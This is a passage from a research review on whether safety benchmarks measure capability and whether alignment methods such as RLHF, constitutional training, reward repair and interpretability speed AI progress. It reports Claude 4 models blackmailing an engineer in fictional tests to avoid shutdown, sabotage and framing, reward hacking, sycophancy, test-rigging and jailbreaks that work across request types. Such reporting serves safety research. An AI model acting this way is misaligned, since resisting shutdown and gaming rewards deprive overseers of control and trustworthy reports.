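The UK government's AI Security Institute also found only a weak link between a model's capability and its safeguards against misuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, differences in scores on a graduate-level science test accounted for under 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097). The institute's experts found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in every system they tested. But for biological misuse, finding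 one took 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort and money a company puts into its defences.

AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, are a harder case. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared the general knowledge of about twenty models from 2024 and 2025 with their conduct as agents. Knowledge had a correlation of 60% with success at multi-step retail tasks, −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 8% with resisting jailbreaks. In a larger sample of about forty models, the correlation was −16% for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 34% for resisting jailbreaks. Among models from the same developer, the correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. After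 the researchers adjusted for knowledge, the identity of the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail rankings and more than half in the jailbreak rankings, though each developer contributed only a few models.

Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Across seven models, they had found a correlation of −64% between two safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. Their audit also found a problem with R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents at work and labels them safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's headline score. On another benchmark, an agent that tries to do something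 harmful and fails counts as safe, so an agent can score well because it is incompetent.

The broadest new measurement is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks for most of its analysis. It found that safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing often rank models in different orders. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. This held for models released both before and after October 2024.

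Desai and colleagues also checked this against individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a statistical model that gave each AI system one underlying ability with another that gave it two, and measured how much the second ability improved predictions of answers they had held back. For pairs of capability benchmarks, the improvement was 0.012 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. It was also 0.012 for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, so a system's general ability was nearly enough to predict its answers on ethics. The clearest exception was refusing harmful requests paired with not refusing harmless ones. The second ability improved predictions most for this pair, by 0.062, and systems that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

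The bias test BBQ shows how capability can affect a safety score. In BBQ, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is then asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

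Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by a language model, tended to rank models alike, and that a shared format predicted this better than a shared subject did. Some of the high correlations from 2024 may therefore arise because ETHICS, TruthfulQA and QuALITY are multiple-choice tests, like many capability benchmarks. The researchers note that they did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing safety benchmarks with one another.

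Like *Safetywashing*, the newer studies find that many safety scores rise with capability because they partly measure capability, and that scores for how models behave under pressure follow a different pattern. They give less support to any fixed figure for the correlation between these behavior scores and capability, since it can be positive or negative depending on which models are included. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also describes capability and safety as only partially correlated, and reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general scaling would predict.

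### The same model, with and without the technique

All of these correlations compare different models, but deciding whether to hold back a technique requires knowing what it does to a given model. Hendrycks and Mazeika had earlier proposed judging each piece of work by its effect on the balance between safety and capability, and one of their examples shows why a technique's effect can differ from the trend across models. They plotted ordinary image classifiers by accuracy and by how well they detected anomalies, which are inputs unlike anything in their training. The more accurate classifiers were also better at detection. Yet some methods improved detection without improving accuracy, which lifted a classifier above the trend, while a method that improved accuracy just moved it along the trend.

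Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary models gain half a point of safety for each point of capability. A technique that adds 12 points of capability and 6 of safety does no more than a larger model would. One that adds 2 points of capability and 6 of safety gains 5 more points of safety than the trend would give, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would count it as improving the balance. Some researchers reply that they have to advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems do not require this, and that the rest of the field will supply the capabilities anyway.

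The correlation between safety and capability scores across models can be negative even when a technique improves both. Suppose five models have capability scores of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 and safety scores of 30, 32, 34, 36 and 38, which is a perfect correlation. The makers of the two weakest models then adopt a technique that adds 2 points of capability and 10 of safety. The order on capability stays the same, but the safety scores become 40, 42, 34, 36 and 38, and the rank correlation drops to −50%. A fund that relied on the correlation would wrongly conclude that this kind of safety has nothing to do with capability. The opposite mistake is also easy to make. If only the richest developers can afford a safety technique that does nothing for capability, their models will lead on both scores and the two will look inseparable.

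The Brier score, an example in *Safetywashing*, reflects both calibration and accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome, so lower is better. It equals the squared calibration error plus a(1 − a), where a is the share of answers that are right. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, a difference due entirely to accuracy. But if a model that is right 60% of the time gives 80% confidence, its score is 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28, and training it to give 60% lowers the score to 0.24 without changing its accuracy. Across chat models, the correlation between Brier scores and accuracy was 95.5%, but the researchers point out that the score can isolate calibration when used on a single model.

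Researchers have considered requiring safety methods to be compared on the same model, but doubted that people would follow the rule. In research on robustness to corrupted images, for example, early metrics controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. This is a good reason to design benchmarks that are hard to misuse in advertising, but comparisons within one model are still just as useful as evidence about a technique.

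The study includes base versions of most of its chat models, but their capability scores can't be compared because the researchers computed the scores for base and chat models separately, each relative to its own group. Llama-3 70B, for instance, scores 4.47 as a base model and 4.58 as a chat model, but the difference of 0.11 doesn't measure the effect of the chat model's extra training.

A direct experiment would apply the alignment technique to one copy of a model and give a second copy the same amount of further training on neutral material, so that extra training alone could not explain a difference. Testers would score both copies on safety and on a wide range of capability tasks, then repeat the comparison with models of several sizes. They would need to measure capability both with careful prompting, which brings out the most a model can do, and with the plain requests of an ordinary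 user. A technique may close the gap between those two scores without adding any ability, and this would still make the model much more useful. Developers of RLHF have published before-and-after scores of this general kind.

*Thomson* (2026), a project on adapting existing models for "sovereign AI", retrained models of two sizes to change what they were aligned to. The models' alignment scores rose by about 75 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while their average accuracy on 18 capability benchmarks, measured under ideal prompting, stayed within a point of its starting value. The share of unsafe requests that the models refused fell by 0.8 percentage points. The researchers had tuned the method partly to limit how much it changed the model's outputs, so the result shows that alignment and capability scores can be separated when people aim for it, but not how often this happens without that effort.

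Ren and colleagues also tested techniques on fixed models. Instructing two small Llama 2 models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2% and 8.8%, and adjusting their internal activity raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%. Honesty scores don't measure the models' other abilities, so the experiment needs capability scores as well.

Even a complete set of such results would settle only the capability test. Testing deployability would need a separate trial with actual users, because benchmark correlations are a poor guide to it. Jailbreak resistance, calibration and obeying rules under attack all have low or negative correlations with capability, yet a bank or hospital would want to check them before buying a model. In *Thomson*, capability scores hardly moved, but a government that wanted a model aligned to its own requirements would probably have found the retrained one much more attractive.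 A regulator who held back only the work that correlates with capability would let all of this work through.

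## Preference training

Preference training means training a model on human or AI judgments of which outputs are better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. By January 2022 OpenAI was using it to train the default language models it sold. Nielsen counts such methods as safety work that the market paid for. There are also scores for the same model before and after RLHF, which benchmark correlations can't provide.

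Most of those scores come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of web text, so it tended to continue a request instead of carrying it out. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story prompts, none about a frog.

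### From ratings to a reward

The first step was ordinary imitation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to produce similar answers.

In the second step, the model produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranked them. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. For each pair, training reduces the loss

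−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the prediction is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13, but if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no contractor has seen.

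In the third step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise

r − β log(π/π₀).

Here π is the probability the model now gives its answer, and π₀ is the probability the model from the first step would have given it. The second term penalizes drift. Without it, the language model may produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. At the usual setting of β = 0.02, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.02 × 4.6, or about 0.09, points of reward. Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with one 100 times the usual strength.

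The prompts and rankings favor usefulness before any reinforcement learning begins. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors who ranked answers for training were told to put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request might be harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The loss and the penalty would work equally well with rankings that rewarded refusal, which Ouyang and colleagues planned to try later. A regulator who examined the algorithm therefore could not tell whether it was alignment research or product development. The contractors' instructions would be more informative, but an instruction to work out what the user wants and do it fits both descriptions.

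### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was also given a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

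Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, which gives companies a commercial reason to do alignment work even if they aren't concerned about AI risk.

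The test was somewhat biased in InstructGPT's favour because many of the prompts came from people already using earlier versions of it. But the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences.

RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The researchers reduced the tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step, so that the model kept practising next-word prediction while it learned to please the reward model. These are the scores for the largest models:

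| Test | Worked examples in the prompt? | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

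With worked examples, the tax on SQuADv2 fell from 17.8 points to zero, and the HellaSwag score rose above its starting point. Without examples, most of the loss on DROP remained. The model from the first step had already fallen to 15.8 on DROP without examples, so both imitating the contractors and reinforcement learning contributed to the loss. In tests on the smallest model, strengthening the drift penalty instead of using the original text failed to restore the scores, even at 100 times the usual penalty.

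OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for all its customers. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, told Fortune (2022) that OpenAI's reviewers and trial customers much preferred it despite its somewhat lower scores on some academic tests. Those tests mostly cover classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' use of the models, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

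InstructGPT gives opposite results on the capability and deployability tests. The largest model gained little on the academic measures and lost some ability, but preference training improved the product so much that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

### New ability and usable ability

OpenAI's release announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), explains this by describing RLHF as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. RLHF used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, so the model could learn little that was new from it.

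The preference figures partly support this explanation. On the log-odds scale that the reward model uses, InstructGPT's 85% preference rate over GPT-3 is 1.73, and its 71% rate over GPT-3 with a good prompt is 0.90, so the prompt alone closed about half of the gap between the two models. In one published example, a user asked what a list does in some code. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT responded with an explanation that was not fully correct. But GPT-3 answered the question in about half of its attempts.

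Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right half the time, and preference training raises this to 95%. If the original model had five attempts and somebody picked out any correct answer, it would already have succeeded 97% of the time. A test of the most the model can do would therefore hardly show the change, even though the product is far better for a user who asks once and can't check the answer.

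The distinction between making old abilities reliable and adding new ones starts to disappear on longer tasks. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that is right 95% of the time at each step finishes about 36% of jobs, while one that is right half the time finishes about one in a million. Task completion is one of the usual measures of capability, so an AI agent that becomes more reliable at each step has in effect gained a new ability.

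The argument from the small amount of training has also weakened. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a widely used way to improve models' reasoning. When it is used for this purpose, the reward can come from checking whether an answer is correct, without human preferences, and the aim is to increase capability. Holding back reinforcement learning on language models to delay alignment would now also hold back one of the main ways to make models reason better.

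*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, discusses the related shallow alignment hypothesis, which holds that some post-training changes refusals and response style more readily than knowledge and reasoning. Researchers have traced refusal to particular components in some models, which suggests that some of this behaviour is modular. The survey warns against concluding that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end, or that such training leaves the core of a model's reasoning unchanged.

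InstructGPT also shows why someone might regret making existing abilities usable. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed other questions, such as how to get out of paying for a car. InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. When prompts told the models to be biased, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.29 on an automatic measure of toxicity that runs from 0 to 1, and the largest InstructGPT scored 0.40. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a model is easier to misuse when it follows intentions better. Later models learned to refuse more, but whoever controls the training can add refusals or leave them out.

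### Whether others would have done it

If RLHF mostly turned abilities into products, the researchers who developed it may have hastened the race they were worried about. Paul Christiano defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He helped start it at OpenAI in 2017 and later led the team that applied it to language models, before leaving in early 2021. In a footnote added long after publication, he makes what he calls a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent. He thinks it may have brought powerful AI a few days closer.

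His main reason is that RLHF was replaceable. Imitating good answers works nearly as well, companies had cruder fixes for the obvious problems, and the more RLHF mattered commercially, the more certain it became that somebody would develop it. His team gained an early start on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same methods for learning from expensive human judgments, and few researchers took these proposals seriously while the basic version looked impractical.

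Christiano also argues that avoiding RLHF would make progress slower at first and more abrupt later, because people would underestimate AI for longer before finding out what it could do. He adds that lower spending now would leave more room for a rapid increase later, and he would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He expects most useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

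A supporter of sequencing could accept the later jump in exchange for having institutions ready for it. This depends on governments preparing in the years before the jump, which is hard to expect if the systems look unimpressive. Christiano says that little work was being done in 2018 to reduce the risk, so a week's delay then was worth little.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier. He estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He also said he had been warning for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use.

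Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, convenient chatbot and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would have been surprised anyway, by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. After Habryka explained that he meant total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added 2–5%. He guessed that its release had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly towards AGI and more companies to join the race. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, whereas Christiano's estimate of a few days is for his own earlier work, so the two men disagree less than a comparison of a few days with 8 to 16 weeks would imply.

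The main disagreement is over how long the world would have waited for something equivalent. Christiano suggested measuring a product's effect by how much money it brings forward and by how long. For example, if a product draws in an extra $10 billion a year and a rival would have released a similar one six months later, the first product accounts for $5 billion. If nobody else would have released one for three years, it accounts for $30 billion.

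Two OpenAI models provide some evidence about the delay. OpenAI sold text-davinci-002, which it made by supervised training, and then text-davinci-003, which it made with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, although one user found the newer generation clearly better at conversation. The models may also have differed in their other training data. More importantly, text-davinci-002 had learned from the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, which is a simpler kind of preference training. A policy that stopped RLHF but allowed this would have achieved little, and a policy that stopped both would have had to forbid companies from training on the answers people liked best.

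The other evidence is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which soon began insulting and threatening users. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result economically unviable. Another commenter blamed bad training instead, noting that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. A third guessed that RLHF does little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a model largely by how well it avoids bad answers. This would explain why Christiano thought RLHF improved quality only modestly, while Habryka thought it determined whether a model was commercially viable.

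*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano, questions the assumption that someone else would soon have done the same work. It argues that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the frontier, under little commercial pressure. Habryka noted that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had made the case to him.

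Habryka's answer matters more for sequencing than for judging one person's career. Christiano asks what would have happened if he alone had worked on something else, but sequencing would require his colleagues to stop too. The delay would then depend on how fast people with no interest in safety would have developed RLHF. There is hardly any historical evidence of this, because people who cared about safety did so much of the early work.

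Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, is most of what anyone in science achieves. That is reasonable, but it means he has to assume his work sped up RLHF by the same amount when he judges its harm as when he judges its benefit.

### The small-share argument

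In a separate forum exchange, Christiano gave a more general reply to worries about spillover. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and gave no thought to spillovers, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He argued that even adding 10% more people to work directly on capabilities would speed it up by perhaps 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and computing power matters so much. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress, so their effect should be smaller still.

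If he is right, stopping all safety research for ten years would delay AI by about five weeks at most, so holding alignment research back would give governments little extra time. Another forum writer added that if researchers stopped publishing safety work and became half as productive, safety research would slow by half while capabilities research would barely slow.

A participant in the exchange objected to the head count because they thought some of the most valuable ideas had come from people concerned with safety, and gave Christiano's own work on human feedback as the leading example. Christiano answered that the field overrates clever ideas and underrates spending money on larger models. He thought people who care about safety had sped up AI mainly by training GPT-3, which was a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities and not a by-product of safety research. Others would also count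 the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make the safety community responsible for a large part of the past decade's progress.

The estimates differ partly because Christiano's 1% covers the by-products of safety research, while the larger figures cover everything that safety-minded people have done, including starting companies. Sequencing concerns the research, so the smaller figure is more relevant. But it is an average, and Habryka argued that a few products have most of the impact. The effect could therefore stay near 1% in most years and far exceed it in a year when a product like ChatGPT is released.

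The argument also concerns the pace of progress, and Christiano concedes much more about deployability. In the same exchange, he called unreliability a major obstacle to many uses of AI, and confident false statements a major obstacle to deployment by companies such as Google. He would rather object to a company releasing and promoting a product than to researchers making one possible. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot well before ChatGPT and used it for research without publicity.

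### AI feedback and written principles

Since ChatGPT's release, companies have relied less on contractors and more on written principles and the judgment of other models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and says it plays a crucial role in training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain some of the methods. They started with a failure in the Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They traced this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations, although the models had learned to use tools and act on their own.

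Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing a dilemma worked just as well with about a tenth of the text.

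Claude did most of the work of producing these conversations. It wrote the dilemmas, drafted the answers, then compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. A model trained on answers without the final rewriting still misbehaved 19% of the time, so the quality of the alignment training depended on the ability of the model that wrote the conversations. Kutasov and colleagues expect newer models to need fewer steps, so capabilities research is already making this kind of alignment easier. Someone who postponed this work could probably catch up faster than people could have in 2022.

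Claude 4 is also a small example of alignment falling behind capability by accident. Anthropic found the problem, which appeared only in fictional tests, while it was still training the models, and released them anyway. Kutasov and colleagues add that laboratories are rapidly expanding the training environments that build capability, and that standard safety data can no longer be expected to cover the results. If alignment work paused, this gap would grow with each new environment.

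Their account also gives some support to sequencing. Anthropic has separate datasets and environments for harmlessness training, which it can add, remove and study independently of those for mathematics or coding. With InstructGPT, a single ranking covered everything. A developer that wanted to hold back this part of its alignment work could at least identify which datasets and environments to withhold.

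### Repairing the reward

Other recent work is much harder to separate from product development. Reward hacking happens when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. InstructGPT had a mild but similar problem. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this. The researchers suspected that they had caused the problem by telling contractors to reward humility, which led the reward model to score hedged answers highly. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can arise in the same way if raters favour answers that agree with them.

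*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts the remedies into three groups. Developers can replace a single score with more detailed and checkable feedback, limit how far training moves the model, or keep updating the judge so the model can't learn the judge's blind spots.

*IR³* (2026) tries to repair the reward by splitting it into a clean part and a part the model exploits. Suppose a flattering answer earns 2 points for substance and 3 for flattery, while a frank answer earns 3 for substance and none for flattery. Ordinary training favours the flattering answer by 5 to 3. If developers count only the clean part, the frank answer wins by 3 to 2. If they subtract the exploited part, it wins by 3 to −1. They can also set a limit on exploitation and raise the penalty whenever the model exceeds it, or select clean answers and train on more of those.

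*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* presents a method that first trains a model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its parameters change. During reinforcement learning, the method allows only changes along those directions, which substantially delays reward hacking.

An AI assistant that rigs tests gives programmers code that doesn't work, and one that praises every plan gives managers bad advice. Correcting either behavior improves both the model's alignment and the product. It can also improve capability, because in reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model that has learned to cheat stops learning to solve the problem. Companies have less reason to give up this work than any other work in this area, and regulators would have the most trouble specifying which part of it to stop.

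### Alignment training that adds no capability

The earlier results from *Thomson* suggest that some alignment training adds nothing to a model's abilities. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test, examining whether models behave badly partly because their training text contains so much about AI behaving badly. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act well.

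The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. On scenarios from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after both models had the same fine-tuning and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, with rates of 34% and 9%.

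Average accuracy on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% if the documents came late in training. Instruction-following stayed at 62%, but the score on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so some of these changes may be chance. The models were also small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well as an agent. Still, measured alignment improved greatly, with no sign of a general gain in capability.

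Other papers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning inevitably causes. It cites one experiment on a reasoning model in which better safety came with larger losses of general ability, and another in which RLHF damaged translation and reading comprehension. Merging models from different stages of training was the most effective remedy in the second experiment. *EvalSafetyGap* says the evidence depends on how researchers train and test their models, and does not justify assuming a loss. The InstructGPT scores fit this view better, since the loss on the same reading test disappeared or persisted depending on whether the prompt included examples.

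A high alignment tax would help sequencing, because companies would avoid alignment methods without being told to, but researchers are trying to lower it. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax so that nobody would have a reason to prefer unaligned models. Tice and colleagues likewise argue that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that are cheap and easy to add. Their method in *Alignment Pretraining* needs no new algorithm, and it kept most of its effect when they confined the documents to the last 1% of training. Work on lowering the tax can pass the capability test because it only restores what a model could already do, yet it also removes one of the last reasons not to use an alignment method.

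## Interpretability

Preference training targets a model's behaviour, and developers often can't explain what it changed inside the model. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings in order to explain, predict or change its behaviour. It seems the easiest kind of alignment work to separate from capabilities research, because inspecting a model doesn't improve it, though the results can still contribute to building and releasing more capable models. Knowing how a model works may suggest a better design, developers may use signals from inside a model to train it, and a company may decide to release a model because an inspection found nothing wrong.

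### How researchers read and change a model

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to something people can name, such as a false claim. A circuit is a group of connected parts of the model that carry out one step of the computation.

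The simplest tool for finding a feature is a probe. Researchers show the model true and false statements, record the activations and average each group. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Only the first number differs, so the probe uses only that number. The probe classes a new statement with activation (2.6, 4) as true because 2.6 is above 2, the midpoint between the two averages. Researchers can also steer the model by raising the first number while it writes, but this makes the model more truthful only if the model uses that number.

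*Representation Engineering* introduced a way to find such directions without labelled examples. The researchers used this method to make a model more honest, which raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points. TruthfulQA scores correlate closely with capability across models, but here the model's knowledge stayed the same and its answers reflected more of it.

Other researchers start from single neurons, the small units of a network. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one image model, the same neuron reacted to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to break activations down into simpler features. Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread this evidence and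 can study most neurons directly. His colleagues support the claim for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%, a result highlighted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

### Better designs

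Some researchers hoped from the start that interpretability would lead to better model designs. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah, a pioneer of the field, thought good tools could let engineers design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, because they would understand why their models work and how to improve them. He considered this a safety benefit, since they would also understand how their models fail.

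The clearest case is H3, a design introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022). A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models instead carry a running summary forward, which takes less computation, but in 2022 they were worse than transformers at predicting language. Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason with two small tasks from interpretability research on transformers. That research had linked a model's ability to learn from its prompt to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

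In the induction task, a special marker appears once in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model has to repeat the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as *a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1*, then sees *a* again and has to answer 2. Existing state space models did badly, so the researchers built a layer that could remember what followed a given token and compare tokens that were far apart:

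output = Q ⊙ D(S(K) ⊙ V).

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, ⊙ multiplies element by element, S is a short memory of recent tokens, and D is a long one. When the model reads the 2, S still holds the *a* before it, so the first multiplication stores the 2 in D. When *a* appears again, the second multiplication retrieves the 2.

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
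|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two transformer-style layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two transformer-style layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. H3 trailed the transformer by 0.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the better of the two older designs, and a hybrid H3 with two transformer-style layers beat the transformer by 1.0. But Gated State Spaces, which failed the induction task, beat the transformer by 0.8 with the same addition. Once a design includes a few transformer-style layers, the lesson from induction heads seems to improve perplexity by only about 0.2 points. Hybrid H3 models also generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers, but that speed came from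 the running summary and faster code, neither of which came from interpretability.

Fu and colleagues scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters, and it outperformed transformers of the same size on most tasks in a standard language test. Tri Dao, one of the two lead researchers, later co-developed Mamba (2023), another state space model. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites both designs, along with a paper that found transformers were still better at copying, a weakness close to the one H3 was meant to fix. It is unknown whether the strongest closed models use H3 or anything descended from it, because their developers keep the architectures private.

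Changes to a model's design can also make it easier to interpret. In the image model that Cammarata studied, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he applied later improvements, which engineers had devised to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret, though the training data and model size were the same. If this holds more widely, models will become easier to interpret even without further interpretability research.

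### Signals from inside the model

Interpretability has a more direct effect on products when developers use its findings to train a model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this at Goodfire to reduce false statements by Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good ones.

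The probes learned from labels produced by a stronger model with web search, and then replaced that model. Over the first 300 steps of training, they cost about $3,818 to run, about a ninetieth of the estimated $344,064 for the stronger model.

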